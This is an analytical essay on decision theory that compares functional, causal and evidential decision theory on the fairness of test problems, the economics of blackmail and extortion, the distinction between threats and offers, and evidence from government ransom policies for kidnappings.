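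Yudkowsky and Soares describe a harder case in a footnote. Someone has a copy of a follower of FDT and punishes anybody who does what the copy does. Suppose there are two buttons and the copy presses the left one. The punisher then punishes everyone who presses left, whatever their reasons, so the game seems to depend only on behaviour. But the follower of FDT always loses, because any reasoning that led her to press right would lead the copy to press right too. Followers of other theories might win. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this unfair and suggest comparing her result with how a follower of CDT would do against a copy of *himself*. They admit they don't know a principled way to make this kind of conversion.

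The conversion replaces a copy of one specific person with a copy of whoever is playing. Newcomb's problem already has the second form, because the predictor models the person who will face the boxes. If she had modelled a single follower of CDT and used that forecast for everyone, box B would nearly always be empty and one-boxers would do worse than two-boxers. So before we ask whether a problem is fair, we have to decide what counts as giving the same problem to someone else.

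That decision can reverse a result. In a case Schwarz calls Procreation, someone knows that having children would make his life miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he probably wouldn't exist, so FDT tells him to have them. A follower of CDT with the same father doesn't have children and lives a better life. Some defenders of FDT say a fairer version would give each person a father who followed his own theory, in which case most followers of CDT would never have been born. Both versions seem legitimate, but the first compares two sons who have the same kind of father, while the second compares two families.

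### Two definitions of a fair problem

Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour "in the dilemma at hand". They haven't been able to find an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival. A looser definition, common among people who work on FDT and similar theories, lets payoffs depend on an agent's choices and policies, but not directly on her algorithm.

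The two definitions can disagree about extortion. Suppose an extortionist looks up how people responded to other extortionists in the past and threatens only those who paid. Two people would both refuse him now, but one of them paid someone else years ago, so he threatens only her. They would behave identically in the present dilemma but get different outcomes, so the problem fails the first definition. It passes the second if a "policy" covers everything a person would do over her life, including her response to the earlier demand, but fails if a policy covers only her responses to this extortionist.

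This matters because most extortionists would probably learn who pays through reputation. On the stricter definition, a theory gets no credit for protecting its followers through their reputation. Its defenders could treat the earlier demand and the present one as parts of a single long dilemma. But then they would have trouble excluding a mind reader who pays $1,000,000 to anyone she expects to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and Yudkowsky and Soares want to exclude her.

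The extortionist uses the record to predict what his target will do about *his* threat, while the mind reader doesn't care what anyone does next. This difference seems to make the extortionist a reasonable test and the mind reader an arbitrary one, but neither definition includes it.

### When a theory's name is evidence

An extortionist could use the name of a theory in the same way. Suppose he demands 1 unit, can do damage worth 10, and knows that a hundred people follow CDT. He expects most of them to pay, so he threatens them all. Ninety pay, while the other ten are proud enough to refuse, as in Schwarz's proposal for making followers of CDT resist blackmail, and lose 10 each. Ten equally proud followers of FDT lose nothing, because he expects followers of FDT to refuse and so never threatens them.

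This case fails both definitions, because people who would behave the same way get different results depending on the theory they follow. But the extortionist is making a forecast from limited information, not acting out of hostility to CDT, and his forecast is right nine times out of ten.

We can tell whether a reaction to a theory is based on a forecast or a grudge by asking whether it would change if the theory's followers behaved differently. Suppose box A in Newcomb's problem contained a $1,000 fine instead of $1,000. Followers of CDT would leave it behind, and Newcomb's predictor would expect this and put the million in box B. Someone who simply hated CDT would leave box B empty anyway. Similarly, if every follower of CDT became too proud to pay, an extortionist who wanted money would eventually stop threatening them.

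So it makes sense to count forecasts based on names when deciding which theory to teach or to be known for. It makes less sense to blame the ten proud people's losses on their way of deciding, since the other ninety caused the threats. A misleading name can also help the person who uses it. Other people's refusals protect someone who says she follows FDT but would secretly pay, at least until there are enough people like her for extortionists to notice.

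It isn't obvious whether these forecasts depend on the agent's decision in the sense that matters to FDT. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* takes FDT to recommend two-boxing if the predictor goes by whether the agent had a professor who two-boxed, because that predictor isn't running her algorithm. An extortionist who goes by the agent's theory is an intermediate case. He may never have modelled this person, but he knows what followers of FDT do, and they do it because FDT recommends it. Schwarz takes FDT to evaluate an act by what would happen if FDT *in general* recommended it, and on that reading the extortionist's forecast does depend on the recommendation.

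### Is the definition neutral?

Schwarz argues that the FDT paper's definition of fairness is "tailored to FDT". The definition requires that an outcome depend only on the agent's behaviour, but "depend" means something different in each of the three theories. If it means that behaviour is evidence about the outcome, EDT will often do better than FDT. Causal theorists would instead ask what would happen if the agent acted differently. On that reading, they will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the payoff also depends on what is in box B, which the agent can't control. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which followers of FDT do better over the long run in many fair problems, though not all, but he doesn't think anyone would choose it unless they were already sympathetic to FDT.

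I think the charge is mostly right about the definition, but it doesn't make every designed problem question-begging.

The buyer who paid $0.20 on Monday could have kept it, and seeing this doesn't require a theory of dependence. Followers of EDT and FDT both keep it, so this test doesn't favour FDT in particular. But the test only covers people who can refuse without losing anything, and the target of a threat usually can't. In the case that Yudkowsky and Soares call mechanical blackmail, refusing costs $1,000,000 once the threat has arrived.

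### Agent Simulates Predictor

People who like the idea of fair problems also disagree about how to apply it. One disputed case is Agent Simulates Predictor, where the agent misses out on the million because it can work out the prediction. A simpler agent that couldn't do so might take one box and get the million.

Some people consider this unfair, because the predictor may only be able to predict agents with simple enough algorithms. Two agents who would make the same choice could then face different predictions. These critics accept that being clever is sometimes a disadvantage when dealing with others.

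Their opponents reply that the problem doesn't look impossible to solve, and that it captures something about real bargaining, where being able to work out the other side's position can hurt you. They worry that calling it unfair is just an excuse for not solving it. Another suggestion is to imagine a long series of these problems, in which the predictor learns from the agent's earlier choices. The predictor would eventually learn the agent's policy however complicated the algorithm was, so the payoffs would depend only on the policy.

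The opponents seem to have the better case, because few realistic predictors read everyone equally well. A driver who judges promises by people's faces will make more mistakes about people with good poker faces. If that were enough to make a problem unfair, Parfit's hitchhiker would be unfair whenever the driver was human, and defenders of FDT would lose one of their best examples.

### Do unfair problems cancel out?

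The critic's 2026 essay, *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, denies that there is a useful line between fair and unfair reactions. It points out that philosophers tend to find followers of FDT silly, which is unpleasant for them, that a government could torture anyone who believed FDT, and that a predictor could pay people for being two-boxers. Defenders of FDT call these cases unfair, but the essay says that Newcomb's problem is unfair in the same way, because it ties the money to how people decide. If defenders reply that they count only the utility that results from the agent's decision algorithm, followers of CDT can say that they get the most utility *causally*, and followers of EDT can say something similar.

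*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a reply to the essay, defends the line by appealing to symmetry, since every problem that pays followers of CDT by name has a counterpart that pays followers of FDT by name. It also pairs two variants of Newcomb's problem. In both, an agent can take $1,000, and she may get a further $1,000,000 depending on what a simulation of her does when it believes that it faces the *ordinary* Newcomb's problem. She gets the million in Newcomb's Revenge if the simulation takes both boxes, and in Newcomb's Apology if it takes only one.

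| Problem | Follower of FDT gets | Follower of CDT gets |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Newcomb's Apology | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Prize for following CDT | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Prize for following FDT | $1,000,000 | $0 |

If each problem has the same weight as its mirror image, the last four rows cancel out. Only Newcomb's problem is left, and FDT wins by $999,000.

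Reversing Newcomb's problem doesn't give CDT an advantage over FDT. If the predictor fills box B only when she expects the agent to take both boxes, followers of both theories will take both, and the theories will tie. One commenter on the reply says more generally that FDT switches to two-boxing when one-boxing is obviously a bad decision. This is a good reason to treat rewards for acts differently from rewards for names, because a theory can tell its followers to act differently but can't make them follow a different theory.

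Another commenter still thinks that Newcomb's problem is unfair to CDT, since the predictor punishes people for picking the most useful option, and "useful" is a causal notion. But the version with a fine in box A counts against this, because taking one box is the most useful option there and the predictor rewards it.

The reply also has to deal with deception. If agents know that Newcomb's Revenge exists, a follower of FDT who seems to face the ordinary problem must consider that she may be the simulation. The reply's author gives an example in the comments. Mini Newcomb uses sums of $1 and $1,000. Bloody Revenge uses $1 million and $1 billion, and the billion goes to agents who would take both boxes in Mini Newcomb. A follower of FDT who cares equally about the two problems will take both boxes in Mini Newcomb, and should do so as long as Bloody Revenge is more than about a millionth as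 likely as Mini Newcomb. The author concludes that a theory gives no definite answer to Mini Newcomb until we specify which other problems an agent might face and how much weight each has. The author thereby concedes a good deal to people who doubt that any ranking is neutral.

It also makes the choice of equal weights important, and extortion shows why symmetry is a poor way to choose them. A selective extortionist threatens only people who will pay, and his mirror image threatens only people who will refuse. Suppose both demand 1 unit, do damage worth 10, and never make mistakes. A payer loses 1 to the first and a refuser loses 10 to the second, so with equal weights paying is much better. But the second extortionist never collects any money, so we should expect to meet very few people like him. This also suggests giving little weight to most people who punish a theory by name, since they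 usually gain nothing by it, and more weight to the seller with two boxes, who does gain.

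## How extortionists treat known payers and known refusers

In a case Yudkowsky and Soares call mechanical blackmail, a blackmailer has information that would ruin both himself and his target. He writes a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, only a payment of $1,000 from the target within 24 hours can stop it. He predicts her perfectly, and he starts the program only if he expects her to pay.

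When a blackmail letter arrives, followers of CDT and EDT pay because they would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so they are safe targets. He leaves a follower of FDT alone because she would refuse. She also would not want to switch to CDT when a letter came, because she thinks an algorithm that switched would attract more letters.

Real blackmailers make mistakes. As with Schwarz's $1 demand, a payer always loses the amount of the demand, and a refuser loses the targeting error ε times the damage on average. So refusing is the better policy when:

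ε < demand / damage

In mechanical blackmail, the break-even error rate is $1,000 / $1,000,000, or 0.1%. At an error rate of 0.09%, a refuser loses $900 on average and a payer loses $1,000, so a follower of FDT refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares add that she pays if the rate is 0.011%, but this must be a slip for 0.11%, because refusing would cost her only $110 on average at 0.011%, compared with $1,100 at 0.11%.

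The margin is much wider in the original version by Soares and Fallenstein, in which a researcher threatens an artificial agent that trades on the stock market. He has a computer virus that will crash the market and lose each of them at least $150 million unless the agent wires him $100 million. If the damage is exactly $150 million, refusing is better as long as he mistakenly threatens fewer than two-thirds of refusers. An extortionist who demands only a small fraction of the damage is therefore harder to refuse than one who demands more, even for a follower of FDT.

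Both calculations assume that payers always receive a threat. If only half do, the largest error at which refusing is still better is also halved, because the result depends on how many times more often payers are threatened than refusers.

### What the extortionist has to lose

The mechanical blackmailer gains $1,000 when a target pays but loses $1,000,000 himself when a target refuses. If *p* is the chance that the target will pay, he makes money on average only when *p* × $1,000 is more than (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000, so he needs to be more than 99.9% sure of payment.

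Tobias Baumann's essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* lists the cost of carrying out a threat among the basic factors that determine whether extortion is feasible, along with the size of the harm and of the demand. In his example, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and $500 of her own, and she demands $1,000 for not pressing it. She gains money on average if Bob is more than one-third likely to pay.

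| | Demand | Damage to target | Cost to extortionist of carrying it out | Refusing is better if ε is below | Threat is profitable if chance of payment is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Stock-market virus | $100 million | $150 million | $150 million | 66.7% | 60% |
| Alice's button | $1,000 | $10,000 | $500 | 10% | 33.3% |
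| Alice's button, if Bob retaliates | $1,000 | $11,000 | $2,500 | 9.1% | 71.4% |

In the last row, Bob has his own button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. Alice now needs to be much surer that Bob will pay before she threatens him. But Bob also loses more each time she wrongly expects him to pay, so his case for refusing is slightly weaker. His button deters Alice only if she believes he would press it, even though retaliating gains him nothing once his money is gone. Baumann thinks people find it easier to commit to retaliation than to extortion, which seems right.

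The sums of money don't include the effects of what other people learn. If Bob pays, others may decide to threaten him too. If he expects paying to bring two more demands of the same size, paying costs him $3,000 in total, and refusing is better up to an error of 30%. Pressing the button could also affect Alice's reputation, by making people unwilling to deal with her or by making them fear her, as they fear the mafia. Baumann suspects that the effect is usually bad for the extortionist but isn't sure.

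So far the extortionist has always carried out his threat. The mechanical blackmailer has to, because he can't stop his program. Alice can choose, and if she follows CDT and will never deal with anyone again, she has no reason to give up $500 to punish Bob after he refuses. Bob might therefore ignore her. But doubt about a threat doesn't always help the target much. *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings* (Elhauge 2016) imagines someone who holds a gun to your head and demands that you change a contract. You would probably sign even if you thought there was only a 1% chance that she would shoot. If Bob considers only the current threat, he should pay if he thinks Alice is more than 10% likely to press the button. For a threat as lopsided as mechanical blackmail, the threshold is 0.1%.

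A blackmailer who needs to be 99.9% sure of payment may still make too many mistakes for refusing to be the better policy, depending on how many refusers there are. Suppose he threatens all the payers in a town and a fraction ε of the refusers. If there are as many refusers as payers, he breaks even at an error rate of 0.1%, which is also the rate above which refusing is the worse policy. If payers outnumber refusers four to one, he breaks even at 0.4%, because he has four times as many payments to cover his mistakes. A refuser then loses $4,000 on average, four times what a payer loses. If refusers outnumber payers four to one, he loses money at any error rate above 0.025%, so refusers facing a blackmailer who stays in business lose less than $250 on average. Refusers are therefore safer where refusing is already common, even though this blackmailer tries to judge everyone individually.

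Alice, by contrast, has threats that cost her little to carry out. If half the people pay, she can threaten everyone and still make a profit.

### Extortionists who threaten everyone

Some extortionists threaten payers and refusers alike, perhaps because checking who will pay takes too much effort, or because carrying out threats earns them enough respect that they don't mind refusals.

Let *s* be the share of extortionists who are indiscriminate, and suppose again that every payer receives a threat. A refuser receives a threat whenever she meets an indiscriminate extortionist, and with probability ε when she meets a selective one. Refusing is better when:

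*s* + (1 − *s*) × ε < demand / damage

If the sums are those in mechanical blackmail and selective extortionists never make mistakes, paying becomes the better policy once more than 1 extortionist in 1,000 is indiscriminate. If the selective ones have an error rate of 0.09%, the threshold falls to about 1 in 10,000, because their mistakes alone cost a refuser nine-tenths of what paying would. If 1% of extortionists are indiscriminate, a refuser loses more than $10,000 on average, even though the other 99% almost always leave her alone. But with the demand and damage in the stock-market case, refusing would still be better even if half of all extortionists were indiscriminate.

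Known refusers also get a misleading sample of extortionists. If 1% of extortionists are indiscriminate and the rest mistakenly threaten 0.09% of refusers, about 92% of the threats that refusers receive come from the indiscriminate ones. So a threat to a refuser probably comes from someone her reputation could never have deterred. If she could be certain which kind of extortionist she faced, she would do better to pay the indiscriminate ones and refuse only the selective ones. Selective extortionists would then have a reason to pose as indiscriminate, or to commit to ignoring refusals.

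When carrying out a threat is expensive for the extortionist, a target can also limit the damage by refusing at random a small fraction of the time. Suppose the target of mechanical blackmail uses a random device to pay 99.8% of the time and refuse otherwise. A blackmailer who knew this would expect to collect $998 and lose $2,000 per threat, so he would leave her alone. If an indiscriminate extortionist threatened her anyway, she would lose $2,998 on average, instead of the $1,000,000 she would lose by always refusing. With 1% of extortionists indiscriminate and the rest accurate, she would lose about $30 on average, compared with $1,000 for someone who always pays and $10,000 for someone who always refuses.

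This method depends on strong assumptions about the blackmailer. He has to be able to tell a 99.8% payer from a 99.95% payer, whom he could threaten at a profit. If he treats both as payers, the first loses nearly three times as much on average as someone who simply pays. He also has to be unable to predict the outcome of the random device, since otherwise he could threaten his target only when she was going to pay. The method is much less useful against Alice. Bob would have to refuse her more than two-thirds of the time to make her threat unprofitable, and he would still lose most of his money on average when she threatened him.

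### When extortionists can't read individuals

A reputation for refusing protects someone only if extortionists can connect it to her. Suppose they demand $1,000 and do $20,000 of damage if refused. If they can tell individual payers from refusers well enough to threaten every payer but only 1% of refusers, a payer loses $1,000 and a refuser loses $200 on average, whether or not her neighbours also refuse.

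Suppose, as in the earlier example, that extortionists know only what share of a town's residents pay. Making a threat costs $100, and carrying it out costs nothing extra. Threats are then profitable as long as more than 10% of the town pays. If 900 of the 1,000 residents pay, the extortionist makes an average of $800 per threat. If one of the 900 refuses, this falls to $799, and he goes on threatening everybody. She loses $20,000 instead of $1,000, and her neighbours are no safer. To make the threats unprofitable, 800 of the payers would have to refuse. They would all be better off if they did so together, but each of them would rather not be among the first.

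The cost of carrying out a threat matters here too. If the extortionist also had to spend $500 to punish each refuser, he would need more than 40% of the town to pay, and 500 converts would be enough.

*Blackmail, continued*, a 2014 essay, argues that even a perfect follower of an updateless theory must sometimes give in to threats. Its example is plea bargaining in the United States. Prosecutors pile up charges so that defendants will plead guilty to a lesser one and avoid a trial. To keep the threat credible, prosecutors occasionally need to take someone who refuses to trial and seek a very harsh sentence. A defendant who announces that she will never take a plea may therefore make herself the one they choose. If all defendants were updateless, they would all refuse and prosecutors would stop making these threats, but most defendants are not updateless.

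One commenter replied that refusers would be safe if they could prove that they would refuse. Another pointed out that the prosecutor would also have to convince the other defendants that he could tell who would really refuse, because otherwise they would see refusers treated leniently and start refusing too. So a prosecutor who knows that a defendant won't plead may still have a reason to punish her. A third suggestion was that the group should pay some members to refuse, choosing those who would lose least by it. This would help if the group could raise the money, but each member would again prefer to leave that to the others.

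Baumann also considers a case where Alice's button destroys $1,000 belonging to each of ten people instead of $10,000 belonging to Bob. If the ten don't coordinate, she may be able to extort them one at a time. If they reliably punish anyone who threatens one of them, she has less to gain from each target but as much to lose as before. Threatening all ten at once is also difficult, because each has a reason to refuse and hope the others give in. Baumann isn't confident that a target benefits from splitting up, and it probably doesn't without a way to organise retaliation.

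If extortionists know nothing about their targets, not even what share of them pay, refusing only adds to the refuser's losses. Suppose that threats reach 30% of people at random. Payers lose $300 on average and refusers lose $6,000, and refusing doesn't reduce the number of threats anyone receives. This ignorance may not last, because an extortionist who sends thousands of demands can count the payments and learn how often people in general pay. His potential targets are then in the same position as the town's residents, but in a much larger town.

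A refuser could try to avoid extortion by announcing her policy. But payers have the same reason to announce that they never pay, so extortionists should believe an announcement only if a payer would lose a lot by making it falsely. A government that has publicly sworn never to pay ransoms loses credibility if it pays one. Most private people would lose much less by going back on their word.

### Threats, offers and hard bargains

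Some people wouldn't call plea bargaining extortion, since prosecutors are using charges that the law allows. The distinction matters because someone who refuses threats but welcomes trade has to be able to tell them apart. Vladimir Nesov's *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* (2010) argues that this is most of the difficulty. A car dealer's customer can pay and have a car, or not pay and go without. Someone whose car will be blown up unless they pay has the same two options, so the options alone don't show which is the threat and which is the trade.

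The entry on coercion in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with the words "your money or your life", which could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. To tell a threat from an offer, we have to compare the proposal with a baseline, which is what would have happened without it. The robber's victim would have kept both her money and her life, while the patient would have died.

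Stuart Armstrong's *extortion and trade negotiations* states this as a set of conditions. The extortionist does best if the target gives in, but the target would have preferred the baseline. Carrying out the threat leaves both worse off than the baseline, and the extortionist would rather back down than carry it out. Mechanical blackmail meets these conditions, except that the blackmailer has given up the option of backing down. A hard bargain doesn't meet them, because a seller who walks away when he can't get a high price leaves the buyer no worse off than if they had never met.

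People disagree about the baseline, and often have a reason to. Armstrong suggests that in the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans' baseline was a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviets' was a world in which countries could station missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States had done in Turkey. A union may treat the company's usual wages as the baseline, while the managers think it is whatever keeps the company profitable.

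What normally happens isn't a reliable baseline for telling threats from offers either. The handout *Coercion* (2026) reports the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises his prices leaves customers worse off than before, but has only made them a worse offer. Robert Nozick, whose 1969 essay started much of the modern debate, described a slave owner who beats a slave regularly and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with an ordinary day, but a threat compared with how people ought to treat each other. Nozick proposed using whichever of the two baselines the recipient prefers. Alan Wertheimer, in his book *Coercion*, asks instead whether the proposal would leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, which often depends on whether it would violate her rights.

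Elhauge thinks moral baselines confuse the matter, at least for the courts. He calls a threat "contrived" if the person making it wouldn't have done the threatened thing if he couldn't make threats. Otherwise he calls it a warning. Suppose a supplier says he will stop deliveries unless his customer agrees to a higher price. If his costs have risen so much that he would have stopped anyway, this is a warning, and the customer is better off for hearing it because they may be able to agree on a price that suits them both. If he would have kept delivering, the threat is contrived, and he is creating the risk of a stoppage so that he can charge for removing it.

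This is different from asking whether he means it. A supplier could deliberately run up debts so that breaking the contract and paying damages becomes cheaper for him than keeping it. His threat to stop supplying would then be sincere. Schelling would count it as a warning, because by the time the supplier makes it, he has his own reasons to stop. Elhauge counts it as a contrived threat, because the supplier wouldn't have taken on the debts without the prospect of a better price.

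For someone deciding whom to refuse, though, the useful baseline is what the other person would do if he expected her to refuse. Several commenters on Nesov's essay suggest something close to this, and one says that we want extortionists to choose somebody else and traders to choose us. Someone known to refuse mechanical blackmail avoids getting the letter, but a customer known to refuse every offer loses the chance to buy a car.

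This baseline differs from Nozick's in the case of the slave. The owner will beat the slave whether or not he expects a refusal, so refusing doesn't protect the slave, however wrong the proposal is. It also differs from Elhauge's in the case of an indiscriminate extortionist, who would do no harm if he couldn't make threats but makes them even to people he expects to refuse. A court can sensibly refuse to enforce any agreement he obtains, because its rule applies to all his victims at once and takes away his profit. One victim acting alone can't do that and may be better off paying.

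The same baseline helps with one of Armstrong's harder examples, in which a photographer sells an adulterous couple the pictures he took of them. He may be blackmailing them, or they may just have been in the background of a picture he would otherwise have published. Or he may have no plan to catch anyone, but photographers who work away from popular meeting places go out of business, so only those near them are left. In that last case, if couples were known never to pay, photographers near the meeting places would have no advantage over the others, and fewer couples would be photographed. Refusing can therefore reduce the number of such demands even when nobody set out to make them, provided enough couples refuse.

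Hard bargains fall somewhere in between. Suppose a car is worth $10,000 to a buyer and $8,000 to the seller, who asks for $9,900. The buyer gains $100 by accepting. But if sellers knew that she never paid more than $9,000 for such a car, the seller would do better to ask for $9,000 than to lose the sale. So she has a reason to refuse high prices that resembles the reason for refusing blackmail, and it also depends on whether sellers can predict that she will refuse. If a seller misjudges her and she walks away, however, she misses only a $100 gain, while the target of mechanical blackmail loses $1,000,000.

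An extortionist can also try to change the baseline by changing what he enjoys. A commenter on Nesov's essay notes that people who play such games would gain by becoming a little sadistic, because their threats would then look like offers. Someone who enjoys blowing up cars will do it even if he doesn't expect to be paid, so an owner who pays him $10,000 to leave her car alone gets something she wouldn't otherwise have had. A general habit of refusing might have stopped him from acquiring the taste if he did so because it made people pay him. But if he always had it, she just loses the car by refusing, and she probably can't tell from his letter which is true.

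## Evidence from ransom policies and repeated games

The benefit of refusing to pay extortionists depends on how much less often they threaten people who refuse. This is hard to measure for blackmail, because victims who pay usually keep quiet. Kidnappings are better documented, and some governments have said for decades that they never pay ransoms. Researchers have also run laboratory experiments in which people play against an extortionist for money.

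Neither kind of evidence tests a decision theory directly. A government that follows CDT will also refuse to pay if it expects one payment to bring enough further kidnappings, and a student in an experiment may refuse an unfair partner out of pride. At best, the evidence shows the effects of a reputation for refusing, whatever the reasoning behind the refusals.

### What a kidnapper can demand

In 1976 the game theorist Reinhard Selten modelled kidnapping as a game between a kidnapper and the hostage's family. *Kidnapping model* (Iqbal, Masson and Abbott, 2017) restates it in full. The kidnapper decides whether to take a hostage and then names a demand D. The family offers an amount C, up to D. Killing the hostage never benefits the kidnapper, but Selten assumes that he may do it anyway if he finds the offer too low. The probability of this is a × (1 − C/D), where a is between 0 and 1, so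 it falls from a when the family offers nothing to zero when it offers the full demand. The police catch the kidnapper with probability q, and if he has released the hostage by then, the family gets its money back.

Let W be the family's loss if the hostage dies. The largest demand that the family will meet in full is:

D₁ = a/(1 + a) × W/(1 − q)

If the kidnapper demands more than D₁, the family offers less than he asked for, and above a second threshold it offers nothing. So he does best by demanding exactly D₁. If W is $1,000,000, a is 0.5 and q is 0.2, he demands about $417,000 and the family pays. If a were only 0.1, he could get only about $114,000, because the family would be less afraid that he would do something that gains him nothing.

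After allowing for the chance of capture, q, the ransom is worth a × W/(1 + a) to the kidnapper, or about $333,000. He goes ahead if this exceeds q × X, where X is his loss if he is caught and punished. Better policing therefore makes kidnapping less attractive, but it also raises the ransom, because families pay more readily when they are more likely to recover the money. With q at 0.4, the demand rises to about $556,000. Iqbal and colleagues add that if the police pursue kidnappers harder after a release than after a killing, killing the hostage can become the kidnapper's best choice.

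In Selten's model, the family decides what to offer after the hostage has been taken, so it pays. The same model implies that a family known to offer nothing would be safe, since the kidnapper would risk capture for no money. If he took a relative by mistake, this family would have a 50% chance of losing $1,000,000, for an average loss of $500,000, compared with $333,000 for a paying family. Refusing is therefore the better policy if kidnappers target refusers less than two-thirds as often as payers. In general, this threshold is 1/(1 + a), which is always above one-half. The threshold is far more favourable to refusers than the one for mechanical blackmail, because Selten's kidnapper raises his demand to the most that the family will pay in full.

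### When a pledge is believed

Few families can become known for refusing to pay ransom before anyone kidnaps a relative, but a government can announce a policy that covers everyone. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, asked when a government would want to bind itself never to negotiate. Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, describe the model. The government first decides how much to spend on protection, which affects how often hostage-taking fails. Terrorists then attack if they expect to gain by it. The government doesn't know how bad the consequences of refusing will be until it knows who the hostages are. If they are important enough, it will regret its pledge, which puts it in the same position as the hitchhiker at the cash machine. Economists call such a policy "time inconsistent".

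In the model, the pledge stops hostage-taking altogether only if terrorists believe it and have nothing to gain except concessions. The government must also know its costs in advance and spend enough on protection to make attacks fail. Sandler and Arce doubt that any of these conditions holds in practice. The Reagan administration traded arms for three American hostages in 1985 and 1986, despite the official policy. Sandler and Arce think that only something like a constitutional amendment or a heavy penalty could stop a government from breaking its pledge.

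The condition about the terrorists' gains matters most when interpreting the statistics. Suppose an attempt succeeds 60% of the time, the publicity from a success is worth 2 to the group, a concession is worth a further 10, and a failed attempt costs 1. Against a government that always concedes, an attempt is worth 0.6 × 12 − 0.4 × 1 = 6.8. Against one that never does, it is still worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8, so the group goes ahead. A group that valued publicity at only 0.5 would expect to lose 0.1 and would not make the attempt. A pledge never to concede, if terrorists believed it, could therefore prevent some kidnappings while many others continued.

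### Whether concessions bring more kidnappings

The United States has officially refused concessions to terrorists since March 1973, when the group Black September took diplomats hostage in Khartoum and President Nixon said publicly that his government would not give in to blackmail. In 2012 David Cohen, a senior Treasury official, said that hostage-takers seemed to avoid Americans and Britons because they knew they would get no ransom.

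Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, tested this claim on kidnappings from 1978 to 2013. They compared the United States and Britain with two overlapping groups, the rest of the European Union and ten countries whose governments reportedly pay ransoms, such as France, Germany and Italy. Their statistical model allows the rate of kidnapping to shift at dates they didn't choose in advance, and estimates how kidnappers' past successes in negotiation affect later kidnappings. They found that these successes encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more over the whole period.

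These are large effects, but the design can't rule out a common cause. A terrorist group that takes over a region where it can hold hostages safely may both collect more ransoms and kidnap more people, even if the ransoms don't encourage further kidnappings.

The countries also differed less in practice than their policies suggest. *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018) cites figures from the study showing that kidnappers won concessions in 10.7% of American cases from 2001 to 2013, compared with 23.8% of cases in the ten paying countries. Before 2001, the rates were 23.1% and 20.2%. Other governments probably made some of the concessions that freed Americans, but a kidnapper who judged by results before 2001 would have had no reason to think that taking Americans was less likely to win concessions.

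Jenkins, who has studied hostage-taking for the RAND Corporation since the 1970s, doubts that the American policy deters kidnappers. He uses a database of kidnappings from 1970 to 2016 that includes 356 Americans, compared with 149 cases for Britain, 143 for France and 108 for Germany. The United States and Britain, which have the clearest policies of refusal, have the highest counts. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* also found no clear link between a country's policy and the number of its citizens taken. It counted 225 American hostages since 2001, 148 Italian, 143 French and 137 British.

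Neither count shows that refusing fails, because neither is a rate. As Jenkins acknowledges, there may be more Americans than Germans in the places where kidnappers operate. More groups may also have a grievance against the American government than against the German one. American cases average only about eight a year, so a moderate effect would be hard to detect.

Brandt and colleagues estimate how many kidnappings there would have been under a different policy, while Jenkins asks whether kidnappings of Americans have fallen or are rarer than those of other nationalities. Their answers are compatible because, if most groups that take Americans would do so for publicity alone, Americans can remain the most frequent victims even though paying ransoms would lead to more kidnappings.

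### Whose policy, and who knows it

Terrorists also use hostages as shields against bombing or to pressure another government, and refusing a ransom doesn't remove these benefits. Islamic State gained attention and recruits by killing hostages, and Jenkins thinks some groups make demands they expect a government to reject so that they can blame it for the deaths.

Private payments make the effects of a national ransom policy harder to judge. The American government discourages families and employers from paying ransoms but has not prosecuted them for paying. A gang that wants money doesn't care whether a government or a company pays. Unknown perpetrators, most of them apparently criminals after money, carried out 118 of the 356 kidnappings in Jenkins's data.

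In the early 1970s, Argentina's government took a hard line on ransoms, so guerrillas turned from kidnapping officials to kidnapping company executives, whose employers paid. Ransoms rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. The officials' reputation seems to have protected them partly by diverting kidnappers to other targets. The case is some of the best evidence in Jenkins's account that kidnappers respond to what they know about a target. It is only one country's history, but it fits the idea of a selective extortionist better than the national totals do.

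This kind of selection requires kidnappers to know whom they are taking. In war zones they often seize whichever foreigner they can reach, and criminal gangs may sell hostages on to terrorists. Jenkins reports that Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton, in a 2015 study for West Point, found little sign that jihadist groups chose victims by nationality, but acknowledged that ransoms might encourage such groups to expand their operations generally. If so, a French ransom could put Americans in danger too, and an American refusal would protect French travellers as much as American ones. Kidnappers would then respond to how often Westerners pay overall, like the extortionist who knows only what share of a town gives in.

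The clearest cases where concessions seem to have encouraged kidnappers come from Brazil. Its government released 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador in September 1969, 40 for the German ambassador in 1970, and 70 for the Swiss ambassador, whom guerrillas seized that December. But kidnappings also continued in neighbouring Uruguay, where the government refused to make concessions. By the mid-1970s they had declined in both countries, which Jenkins attributes mainly to the destruction of the groups responsible. In Selten's terms, the governments had raised the kidnapper's chance of capture and the penalty for being caught. That would reduce kidnapping whether or not anybody met the kidnappers' demands, so it can easily hide the effect of a ransom policy.

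### What refusing costs the hostages

Even if refusing to pay ransoms prevents kidnappings, it may cause more deaths than it averts. New America found that jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from the European Union but only 25% of their American hostages and 33% of their British ones. In Loertscher and Milton's data, jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of their other Western hostages.

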